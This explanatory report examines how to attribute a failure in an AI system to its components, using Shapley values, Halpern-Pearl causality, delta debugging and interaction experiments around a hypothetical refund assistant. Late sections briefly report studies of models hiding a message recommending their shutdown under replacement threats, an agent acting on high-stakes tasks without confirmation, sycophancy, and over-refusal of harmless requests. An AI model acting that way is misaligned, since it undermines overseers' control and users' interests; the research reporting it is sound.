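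For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls to find interactions among up to five of them. That is far fewer than the more than 79 million possible interactions, but it still takes a lot of computation with a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when several inputs have a large interaction, smaller subsets of those inputs usually do too. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern easily, so they train a set of trees to predict the model's output and extract the interactions from the trees.

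Both methods would suit a failure that occurs only when four prompt lines are present together. Only 15 effects would differ from zero, one for each combination of one or more of those lines. But a random half of the prompt would contain all four lines in only about one test in 16. If the failure needed ten lines, it would appear in about one test in 1,024, and the investigator would probably miss it. Neither paper tested the components of a deployed system, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

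### The choice of reference

Suppose the memory note was already in last week's system, which worked. If the investigator uses that system as the reference configuration, the note hasn't changed, so it is left out when the failure is divided. The model, the prompt line and the page now get 13 points each. The memory team's bill falls from $9,750 to nothing, although the failing system is the same.

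Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice of default model matters in their agent. They repeated the robot-control tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default and checked whether pairs of tested models kept the same ranking. For reasoning, 91.67% of the pairs did, but for reflection only 58.33% did, compared with about half if the models were shuffled at random.

Defenders of Shapley values reply that every explanation involves a comparison. *The Explanation Game* (2019) treats the shares as an answer to why one outcome occurred rather than another, and advises choosing a reference that fits the question. It also warns that the same input can have a positive share with one reference and a negative share with another. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) gives much the same advice.

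In that sense, the two bills don't conflict, because one covers what changed since last week and the other covers what changed since the four components were all old. This is a good answer for an engineer, but it is less satisfying when money is at stake, because each party will prefer the question that gives it the smallest share. The retailer should agree on the reference with the other parties before anyone calculates the shares.

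It should also agree on what counts as a component. If the investigator treats the note and the page as one component, there are three components with 13 points each, and the two documents' combined share drops from 19.5 to 13. Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem with duplicate inputs to a predictive model, where two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers. If the aim is to divide a bill, counting each responsible party as one component seems sensible, but Shapley's axioms don't require it.

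### Combinations that never occur

Shapley values give weight to configurations that nobody would deploy. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection about predictive models, where the calculation feeds the model inputs unlike any it saw in training. If a model's third input is always the product of the first two, changing it alone creates an impossible case. They cite researchers who built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so the Shapley values made the models look fair.

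*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of inputs should not count. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an input irrelevant to a prediction can get a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero.

The objection is weaker for the components of an AI system. An engineer can usually install the old model with the new prompt line and measure how often it fails, even if no customer has ever used that combination. When she can't, *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends a reference distribution that keeps to realistic combinations. Kumar and colleagues discuss another option, averaging only over orders that make causal sense, such as those that put causes before effects. But this can change the shares drastically. If the note must go in before the page, the page gets all 39 points of a joint failure, and the note gets all 39 points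 of a redundant one.

Sometimes the investigator has only the logs, and they don't include the combinations she needs. Suppose an agent retrieves exactly two memories for every request and fails 20% of the time. It might fail just as often without any memories, in which case they do no harm. Or it might never fail without them, and each memory might add 10 percentage points to the failure rate. The logs fit both explanations equally well, because the agent always ran with two memories.

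*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, its logs don't determine the memories' Shapley values, however long the logs are. In 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks, the logs didn't determine the Shapley value of any memory. The solution is to vary what the agent retrieves. On one benchmark, Behnam pooled the memories, varied how many the agent retrieved and included some that it rarely used. The fraction of memories with a determined value rose from 0.1% to 79.7%, while accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

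### Effects that cancel

The Shapley value of the instruction to quote the policy page is +5.5 points, the same misleading average as its main effect. If the instruction's two effects had been −15 and +15 instead of −4 and +15, its Shapley value would have been zero, the same as for a component that does nothing. Liu reports a Shapley value of +0.004 for self-evaluation. Adding self-evaluation to tool use alone lowered the small model's score, but adding it to tool use plus structured reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271.

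The dividends show the opposite effects again. They are −4 for the instruction alone, 0 for the outdated page alone and +19 for the two together. An investigator who has run every combination can report them without running more tests. With ten components she would have 1,024 dividends, too many to read, but she could list the largest.

Shapley values help when the opposite effects belong to different components. In CapaBench, putting GLM-4-Air in all four modules lowered success on ticket ordering by only 4.9 points, which might not seem worth investigating, but the shares were −19.5 for planning and +17.2 for reasoning. Keeping the old planning module and replacing the other three might work much better than using all old or all new modules, although a developer would have to test that.

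### Shares and repairs

A share of 9.75 points doesn't predict what a repair will achieve. In the refund case, restoring any one component removes all 39 points. If any one of the four had been enough to cause the failure, each would still have a share of 9.75, but restoring only one would remove none of the points. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing a single input is only one of the many contributions that the Shapley value averages.

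They add that people don't usually explain things by averaging. In an example they take from the philosophy of explanation, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. In our case, the prompt line corresponds to the temperature and the two documents to the mutations. The Shapley value gives the line four times the share of either document, but a reader can't tell from the number 26 that deleting the line would be enough to prevent the failure.

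People can misread Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, and still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Equal shares could also mislead the retailer, because the failure rates don't measure negligence. If the policy team ignored three warnings about the outdated page, the retailer might reasonably charge it more than $9,750. Some critics even argue that shares of a joint cause are meaningless.

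It is best to use Shapley values only for dividing a total, as they were designed to do, and to choose repairs from the failure rates themselves. In one episode from Sharma's experiments, two faulty messages together caused a $28 loss. Each had a Shapley value of $14, although repairing either one would have saved the full $28. The experiments also suggest that choosing repairs directly takes far fewer reruns. Across the planted infrastructure failures, computing the Shapley values took an average of 280.1 reruns per episode, while finding the smallest set of messages whose repair removed the loss took 2.3.

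## Naming the smallest combination that produces the failure

The retailer's investigator could also report the failure without dividing the blame among its causes. She would write that the assistant makes the forbidden promise in 40% of conversations when the new model, the prompt line, the memory note and the outdated page are all in place, and in 1% when any of them is missing. Some scientists who have studied joint causes think there is nothing more to report and that percentages of blame for such a failure are meaningless. But she still needs a rule for deciding which conditions to include.

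The obvious rule is the but-for test used in law, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Restoring one component of the failing system applies this test experimentally. In the refund case, all four components pass. If either the note or the page is enough by itself to produce the failure, neither passes, and the failure seems to have no cause.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the problem with two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but we still want to call her throw the cause.

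### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) describes a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house wouldn't have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. But it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient. Mackie called this an inus condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

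In the refund case, the sufficient set has four members, and it is no longer sufficient if any one is removed. Mackie would call each member "at least" an inus condition, since no other set produces the extra promises. When the promise needs the prompt line plus either document, there are two sufficient sets, the line with the note and the line with the page.

For something to have caused a particular event, Mackie also normally requires that every sufficient set present included it. The prompt line meets this requirement because it belongs to both sets. Mackie's example is a cricketer whose injury stops him batting and also leads his substitute to drop a vital catch. Either his not batting or the dropped catch would have lost the match, and the injury led to both, so it caused the defeat.

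The two documents don't meet the requirement, and neither do the causes of a redundant failure. Mackie accepts this. He thinks that if two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, we would hesitate to say of either one that it caused the death. That may be true of ordinary speech, but it doesn't help an investigator who has two bad documents to fix.

Mackie also noticed that the answer depends on the comparison. Radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now and didn't before, but it can't explain why he has it and other men with the same exposure don't. The retailer's investigator chooses the comparison when she picks a reference configuration, so the set she reports depends on that reference, as Shapley values do.

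### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, kept the but-for test but allowed the investigator to apply it in altered circumstances. Under their definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- Changing the event would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts held fixed.
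- No smaller part of the event meets the other two conditions.

Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 definitions of actual causation let the investigator hold the other facts at values they didn't really have, within limits, while Halpern's 2015 definition allows only their actual values.

Halpern compares the versions using the example of a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause under every version. If either was enough, each is still a cause under the earlier versions, because the fire would have depended on the lightning had nobody dropped the match. The 2015 version doesn't allow us to suppose that nobody dropped the match, because somebody did. Under that version, the lightning and the match together are one cause, and each is part of it.

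For the refund assistant, the 2015 version gives four causes when all four components are necessary, but a single cause made up of both documents when either document is enough on its own. Halpern sees merit in both approaches. The earlier versions let us call the lightning a cause, as people naturally do, and the 2015 version distinguishes joint from redundant failures.

The definition can also use details from the log of a conversation. Suppose the assistant reads its memory first, finds the note, and never opens the policy page. Without the note, it would have opened the outdated page and made the same promise. But if the investigator keeps the page closed, as it was in the log, removing the note prevents the promise. The note, not the page, therefore caused this promise, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle. The retailer should still replace the page, because it would lead to the same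 promise once the note was gone.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, acknowledges that two closely related models of the same events can give different causes. He considers this a strength because people then have to argue about which model better represents the world. The definition also assumes that the same conditions always produce the same outcome, which is a greater difficulty for AI systems.

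### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern extend the original definition by giving each cause a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *N* is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so *N* is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

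In the refund case, each of the four components has a degree of 1. If either document alone is enough to produce the promise, each has a degree of 1/2, because the investigator must remove one document before the promise depends on the other. If the promise needs the prompt line plus either document, the prompt line has a degree of 1 and each document has a degree of 1/2.

These numbers add up to 4 in the refund case and 1 in the redundant one, so they aren't shares. They are more useful than Shapley values for choosing a repair, because a degree of 1 means restoring that component alone is enough to prevent the failure.

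Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility they should have expected given what they knew. Suppose the model's supplier thought there was a 5% chance that a customer would have the other three components in place. Its degree of responsibility would be 1 if the customer did and 0 otherwise, so its degree of blame is 0.05. A policy team that knew about the other three would have a degree of blame close to 1. Chockler and Halpern caution that moral responsibility also depends on intentions and on what else the person could have done.

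### Why some scientists reject shares

Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that it is "conceptually impossible" to give quantities to causes that interact to produce a single event. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But suppose one man only mixes mortar and his partner lays every brick. Comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would then be an absurd way to measure what each man contributed.

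Epidemiologists reach a similar conclusion by calculating the share of cases each cause accounts for. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives a made-up example in which people who smoke and drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. The rate would be 3 if they drank but didn't smoke, and 4 if they smoked but didn't drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of the cases and alcohol for 67%. These add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes and are included in both percentages. Rothman had published the underlying model in 1976.

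Rothman and Greenland add that such a sum has no upper limit. The four restorations in the refund case overcount in the same way.

Chickens develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds white corn, and concludes the trait comes from the diet. Two retailers could disagree in the same way. A retailer that runs the new model everywhere but has notes for only some customers would blame the notes. One that has notes for everyone but is still testing the new model on some customers would blame the model.

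Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit for a trait in one individual, though one of them may account for more of the variation across a population. Lewontin objects that population figures depend on the mix of genes and environments in that population, and so don't carry over to another.

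People who divide blame by an explicit convention can accept all of this. They see a Shapley value as the result of applying stated rules to a bill that somebody has to pay, and the bricklayer and the mortar mixer still have to be paid. This is a good reason to use Shapley values to divide money, but it doesn't justify telling an engineer that the new model was a quarter of the cause.

The investigator should also report a failure rate with each set, so that an engineer can decide which to repair first. If the note raises the failure rate by 30 points and the page separately raises it by 9, a bare list would contain two sets of one component each and would not show that the note matters more.

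### Searching by halves

With four components, she can read the smallest failing set from the table of 16 failure rates. For larger systems, Zeller developed a faster method called delta debugging in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999). The method starts with a program that worked yesterday and a list of changes that make it fail today.

The method splits the changes into two halves and tests each half alone. If one half fails, the search continues inside it. If both halves pass, the failure must require changes from both, which Zeller calls interference. The method then searches each half in turn, with every change in the other half still applied. It stops dividing when it reaches a single change.

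The refund case takes six tests.

| Test | New components installed | Failure rate | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, prompt line | 1% | |
| 2 | Note, page | 1% | The failure needs something from each half |
| 3 | Model, note, page | 1% | |
| 4 | Prompt line, note, page | 1% | The model and the line are both necessary |
| 5 | Model, prompt line, note | 1% | |
| 6 | Model, prompt line, page | 1% | The note and the page are both necessary |

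The last four tests are the same as restoring each component alone, so delta debugging saves no tests here. It saves many more on a long list. In a thirty-line system prompt, it finds a single bad line in at most ten tests, and it would take only 58 even if the failure depended on all thirty lines.

Zeller tried the method on GDB, a debugging program whose new release no longer worked with his own software, DDD. The two releases differed by 178,000 lines, which he grouped into 8,721 changes. After 470 tests and 48 hours, the search found the cause, a message that now began "Argument list" instead of "Arguments". DDD couldn't read the new wording. Grouping related changes cut the search to 289 tests and 20 hours. Both of his case studies ended with a single change, so they show that the method works on large systems but not how well it handles real failures that need several changes at once.

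### What the search assumes

Zeller's basic method guarantees a smallest failing set only under certain assumptions, one of which is that every combination of changes runs. Most of the first 457 tests on GDB gave no usable result, so he extended the method to try smaller groups of changes.

Another assumption, which Zeller calls monotony, is that adding more changes never stops a failure. An instruction that prevents the promise in some configurations would violate it, and the search might then return a set with unnecessary members.

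The method also assumes that only one set is responsible. If several sets are, it returns one of them, and Zeller advises undoing that set and searching again. This works when either document alone is enough to cause the failure. The first search finds the note, she restores it, and a second search finds the page.

Undoing the whole combination at once can leave a cause in place when the assistant's promise needs the prompt line plus either the note or the outdated page. The search might return the line and the note. If the investigator undoes both, the failure stops because the line is gone, but the outdated page remains. She should undo one member at a time. When she undoes only the note, the assistant still fails 40% of the time, and a second search returns the line and the page.

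For AI systems, the most troublesome assumption is that a configuration always gives the same result. Suppose the outdated page alone causes the 40% failure rate, and she runs one conversation per test. She would correctly blame only the page about 16% of the time. About 13% of the time, every test would pass and she would report that the failure needs all four components. Random passes can make a failure seem to need more components than it does, because the method treats each pass as evidence that a necessary component is missing.

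She can fix this by repeating each test. If she runs 20 conversations per configuration and counts a configuration as failing when at least three contain the promise, she classifies it correctly about 99% of the time. She would need many more conversations to distinguish a 5% failure rate from 1%.

### Delta debugging on prompts

*DDOR* (2026) applies delta debugging to language models to find the smallest fragments of a prompt that make a model refuse a harmless request. In one example, a user asks how to create a misleading email for a security training exercise, and the search isolates a fragment about creating something misleading. *DDOR* then combines fragments in pairs to write new harmless requests, such as one about deceiving the audience at a magic show, and tests whether the model refuses those too.

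Monotony is the assumption that a failing input will still fail when more is added to it. It seems doubtful for refusals, because adding words to a request can make its purpose clear and stop the refusal. A fragment that triggers a refusal on its own may not trigger one in a longer prompt, so a developer should test it in the prompts people really send.

*SkillReducer* (2026) uses the same search to shorten the descriptions that determine when an agent uses a particular skill. It looks for the smallest set of clauses that still leads the agent to the right skill, whereas Zeller looked for the smallest combination that still produced the failure.

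*SEDCoT* (2026), a method for translating old COBOL programs with a language model, illustrates another danger. If a test records only whether an input passes or fails, the search can shrink the input until it triggers a different fault from the original. The refund investigator should therefore count only forbidden promises as failures. If she counted every bad reply, she might find a set of components that makes the assistant rude instead of the set that makes it give forbidden promises.

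### From failing sets to repairs

A repair must remove at least one member of every failing set. If there is only one set, removing any member is enough. If there are several, the engineer must remove either a member that all the sets share or several members that together include at least one from each set.

| Failure | Smallest failing sets | Smallest repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Needs all four components | Model + line + note + page | Any one of the four |
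| Either document is enough | Note; page | Note + page |
| Prompt line plus either document | Line + note; line + page | Line; or note + page |

The repairs in the last column are also the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. An engineer who wants only a repair can search for one directly, as Sharma did with faulty messages. But the failing sets also show which faults remain after a repair. For example, if the retailer deletes only the prompt line, the two bad documents are still there.

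### The objection to "root cause"

Many companies call the result of such an investigation the root cause. Richard Cook, a physician who studied medical accidents, objected to the phrase in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that serious accidents in complex systems need several faults at once, and that people single out one of them more because they want to assign blame than because they understand the failure. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that investigators choose fairly arbitrarily where to stop tracing events backwards. She would prefer them to ask why the organisation's controls didn't prevent the accident.

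Rothman and Greenland suggest one reason people settle on a single cause. A light needs wiring, power and a working bulb as well as a switch, but we say the switch turned it on because the switch was the last thing to change. A company that blames a failure on its latest release may be making the same mistake.

Even Zeller's GDB result partly supports the objection. The failure needed both a changed message in GDB, one out of 178,000 lines, and a version of DDD that expected the old wording, although the message alone looks like a perfect root cause. Zeller first reversed the change in GDB, and a later version of DDD could read the new message, so either repair worked. The search could find only the change in GDB because he had held DDD fixed.

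A minimal failing set has the same limitation. It can contain only components that the investigator switched, so the retailer should also ask why nobody withdrew the old policy page or tested for forbidden promises before release.

But an investigator who accepts the objection has no clear place to stop, since there are always more background conditions to include, just as every fire needs oxygen. An explanation that involves the whole organisation is also harder to test, because nobody can repeat the same events with a more careful policy team. And some failures do come from only one of the changes tested, so a team that insists on several causes will waste time looking for others.

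## How often components interact, and how to tell an interaction from noise

An investigator can restore components one at a time and trust what she finds if the components rarely interact, but she has to test combinations if they often do. Nobody has counted interactions across a representative set of AI failures, but engineers have counted them in other systems.

In *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) reanalysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. They called an effect active if it stood out from the noise. About 41% of main effects were active, compared with about 11% of interactions between two factors. Even so, a system can have as many active interactions as active main effects, because it can have many more pairs than components. Ten components form 45 pairs, so at these rates about four components would have an active main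 effect and about five pairs would have an active interaction.

Software testers instead count how many conditions must hold together before a fault appears. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In an earlier study of recalled medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of 109 flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In an early Mozilla browser and Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule.

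This evidence suggests that joint failures are common in software but seldom depend on many conditions. But the counts cover only faults that somebody managed to explain. Only 109 of the 342 device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and a fault that depends on five conditions is presumably harder to write up than a fault that depends on one. The conditions were also mostly inputs and settings in programs that behave the same way every time. Replacing a language model is a much bigger change than adjusting a setting, so these figures are only a rough guide to AI systems.

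### Thirty-two versions of one agent

Liu comes closer to the retailer's problem. The study built an agent from five components, each of them a block of text in the prompt:

- planning
- tool use
- memory
- structured reasoning, which prescribes a format for each step
- reflection, the self-evaluation prompt described earlier

Liu tested all 32 subsets with Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 questions each from HotpotQA, where answers require facts from more than one article, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Liu then ran all 32 subsets on HotpotQA with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and smaller selections with two Qwen 2.5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. In total, there were 118 configurations and more than 32,000 evaluations. Liu also repeated 16 of the Llama 3.1 8B configurations on HotpotQA with ten random seeds.

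The full agent did not clearly beat the best agent with fewer components in any setting. HotpotQA scores measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Over ten seeds, the small Llama averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. On GSM8K, the agent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection solved 43% of the problems, compared with 24% for the full agent and 22% for the agent with tools alone.

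Structured reasoning gave opposite results depending on where Liu started. These are the HotpotQA scores from the first seed:

| Other components present | Without structured reasoning | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.217 | −0.067 |
| Tools, planning, memory and reflection | 0.142 | 0.210 | +0.068 |

Removing structured reasoning from the full agent lowers the score, but so does adding it to an agent that has only tools. Two developers who each tested one of these changes would reach opposite conclusions about whether to include structured reasoning.

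Perhaps both would be right, since a fixed format might help a small model keep track of a crowded prompt but get in the way of a short one. Liu found many such reversals. In 18 of the 20 cases where a component's effect improved most from a smaller set to a larger one, the component hurt in the smaller set and helped in the larger one.

The other possibility is noise. Each score in the table comes from one run of 100 questions, and when Liu repeated a configuration with different seeds, its scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.04. The two changes differ by 0.135. That difference is calculated from four such scores, so its standard error is about 0.08. A gap of 1.7 standard errors is weak evidence, especially when it is one of the more striking among hundreds of comparisons. None of Liu's 20 largest cases was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

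Over ten seeds, adding structured reasoning to an agent with only tools lowered performance by an average of 0.018 rather than 0.067, and a drop that small could easily be chance. Liu reports no ten-seed average for the agent with everything except structured reasoning, so the evidence for the effect of adding it to that agent comes from a single run.

### Do the components simply add up?

Liu concludes that the components' effects mostly add up. A model with one number for each component and no interactions explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs raises this to 93.7% but makes the model's predictions worse. When Liu predicted each configuration's score from the other 31, the simple model explained 87.2% of the variance and the pairwise model 74.8%. Liu infers that developers can assess each component independently.

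Tool use accounts for most of that fit. The figures in the rest of this subsection are calculated from Liu's published scores, and Liu does not report them. The 16 configurations with tools average 0.204 and the 16 without average 0.043, a difference that explains 86% of the variance. Liu acknowledges that the gap exists partly because the tool instructions also told the agent how to submit an answer. Agents without those instructions could hardly score at all.

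An operator choosing between working systems would care about the 16 configurations with tools. Among those, main effects explain only about 37% of the variance. The table gives each effect as the average of eight scores minus the average of the other eight.

| Effect among the 16 configurations with tools | Size |
|---|---|
| Planning | −0.032 |
| Memory | −0.029 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.018 |
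| Reflection | +0.008 |
| Structured reasoning × reflection | +0.040 |

The interaction between reasoning and reflection explains about 26% of the variance, more than any main effect. This result alone doesn't show that Liu was wrong or that interactions dominate.

But the data don't support that either. With a standard deviation of 0.04 between seeds, each effect in the table has a standard error of about 0.02, so even the largest is only two standard errors from zero. Under Liu's leave-one-out test, the main-effects model predicts a missing score among these 16 configurations worse than the average of the other 15 does, and the pairwise model does worse still. The 16 scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, about what Liu would get by running one configuration 16 times, so much of the difference between these agents may be luck.

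### An interaction that shrank

The ten-seed results offer a better test of reasoning and reflection. For an agent that has tools but no planning or memory, the difference of differences can be worked out from the first seed and then from the ten-seed averages:

- first seed: 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126
- ten seeds: 0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = +0.045

The standard error of the second figure is about 0.022 if the four averages vary independently, so the interaction is again about two standard errors from zero. The first seed appears to be one of the ten. If so, the other nine average about +0.036. The same calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model gives −0.022, from a single run.

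A small positive interaction probably exists in the small model, about a third as large as it first appeared.

Shrinkage like this is normal. Liu singled out this interaction because it was the largest in the first run, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. Liu did label it exploratory, and found almost no sign of it on GSM8K.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, scores differed little between configurations. The agent scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components. Liu suggests that unnecessary components interfere less with more capable models. If so, interactions like these may matter less in current systems than in an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. But a benchmark average is a poor measure of rare harmful failures. An agent could score 0.398 in two configurations but make a forbidden promise in only one of them, once in a thousand conversations.

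### Prompts without sampling noise

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, asked two models to complete "3+2=" after 8,192 different prompts. Each prompt could include one of seven instructions, such as "Pretend you're a math expert", and any selection from ten worked examples, five of them wrong. To avoid the noise that comes from sampling answers, they measured the probability that each model's next word would be "5".

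Main effects explained 72% of the variation for Mistral 7B and 76% for GPT-OSS 20B. Because the experiment covered every combination and involved no sampling, nearly all of the remaining 28% and 24% must come from interactions. Adding interactions among up to four examples raised the explained share to about 85% and 80%. Much of the rest presumably comes from interactions between the instructions and the examples, which the regressions did not include.

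Many of the interactions were between two wrong examples, and these mostly offset each other. In Mistral, "1+3=2" and "1+0=2" each lowered the score, but together they did less damage than the sum of their separate effects, which is a mild form of redundancy.

Interactions are clearly real in this setting, but main effects still account for about three quarters of the variation. It is doubtful how far this carries over to a customer-service assistant, because the task was a single sum.

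*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, presented at ICML in 2026, used a more realistic task. It ran about 4,000 ablations of an agent across 100 machine-learning competitions. Repeatedly running and revising the code mattered most by far, while memory and planning made little difference on average. This supports using single ablations to find a dominant component, but it doesn't establish that memory and planning are harmless everywhere.

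### Experiments on harmful behaviour

Several recent experiments have crossed components while measuring unsafe or unwanted behaviour, which is closer to what the retailer's investigator needs.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and analysed 60,112 responses. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points.

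These averages hid a large interaction with the model. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, a difference of 35.6 points. With about 500 questions in each condition, the standard error of that difference is at most about 4.5 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain it.

It is less clear what the interaction means, because map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options before the model worked on the parts of a question. Gringras found that switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed sycophancy scores by nearly 20 points even without map-reduce, so the scaffold may have changed what the benchmark measured as well as how the models behaved.

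*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports a reversal within a single model. The experiment varied whether the system prompt and the user's prompt emphasised security, and measured recall, the percentage of relevant cases the model caught.

| | Neutral user prompt | Security-focused user prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% | +14.6 |
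| Gemini 3 Flash, security system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% | −12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, neutral system prompt | 45.1% | 71.1% | +26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, security system prompt | 97.8% | 93.1% | −4.7 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the user's prompt matters a good deal, but its effects go in opposite directions and largely cancel out, so the main effect is only +0.9 points. Looking only at the main effect would make the wording seem almost irrelevant. The same pattern appears in a second model, which makes a fluke less likely, although the two models come from the same family.

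Other experiments found weaker or less consistent interactions. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) combined different system objectives with manipulative phrasing from users. In Qwen3 models, each contributed to deference almost independently of the other. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, some system objectives significantly weakened the effect of the manipulation.

*The Compliance Trap* (2026) studied misleading memories in agents that operate websites. It tested all four combinations of two features of these memories, including whether they referred to real buttons and labels. The measured interaction was at most a third the size of the larger main effect. But with 32 tasks per combination, the standard error of the interaction could be as high as 18 percentage points if the results were independent. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a sizeable interaction.

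Some failures need both a stored memory and a later task. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, where doing so was harmless. The agent remembered the request and later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. The scenarios were designed to provoke such failures, so they show that these failures can happen, but not that they are common.

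In these results, interactions between the model and other components look common. Memory's effect on sycophancy also varied by model in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. There is less evidence about interactions among prompts, memories and documents when the model stays the same. Researchers tend to test combinations of components that they expect to interact, which would make interactions look more common than they are.

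### The largest data set

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, may already contain the most useful data on how often components interact. It collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, where a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. The study varied 12 factors independently and at random, including the model's stated goal, threats to replace it and instructions to act on its own initiative.

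The main regression estimates a single effect for each factor, with no interaction terms, so it can't measure how often factors interact. Some comparisons between models do suggest interactions. For example, adding irrelevant material to the scenario increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. The effects of a stated goal and of a conflict with the model's goal were more consistent, and 92% of the large ones were increases in unsanctioned behaviour.

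Järviniemi and colleagues have published their transcripts, so other researchers could add the missing interaction terms. The data would still leave gaps, because many models never misbehaved in some of the scenarios, and an interaction can't be estimated when every observed rate is zero. GPT-5, for example, misbehaved in 30% of its runs in one scenario and in none of its runs in the other ten.

### Starting from a failure

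They also describe a mistake that can affect any incident investigation. Suppose a researcher keeps editing a scenario until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat to the model and sees less misbehaviour. She may conclude that the threat was responsible. But she stopped editing when she saw a bad result, and that result was probably partly due to chance, so the next run would probably have looked better whatever she removed.

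Chance alone can make a configuration look much worse than it is. Suppose a company tests 20 configurations with 20 conversations each, and all of them have a true failure rate of 5%. The chance that at least one will fail in three or more conversations, an apparent rate of 15% or higher, is 79%. If the investigator picks that configuration and restores any component, the rate will probably drop back towards 5%, and that component will appear to be the cause. If she restores several in turn, each will appear to be a cause, which resembles a joint failure.

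She can avoid this by measuring the failing configuration again, with new conversations, when she tests the swaps. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing their edits on randomly chosen combinations of factors instead of the one most likely to produce misbehaviour.

Testing many interactions creates a similar risk. Four components have 11 possible interactions. If none of them is real, and the tests are independent with a 5% false alarm rate each, there is about a 43% chance that at least one interaction will look significant.

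### Why interactions need more data

Suppose an investigator divides *N* conversations equally among the four combinations of two components, and the outcome has a standard deviation of *σ* in each. A main effect compares one half of the conversations with the other half, so its standard error is

√(*σ*²/(*N*/2) + *σ*²/(*N*/2)) = 2*σ*/√*N*

The difference of differences uses four averages, each from only a quarter of the conversations:

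√(4 × *σ*²/(*N*/4)) = 4*σ*/√*N*

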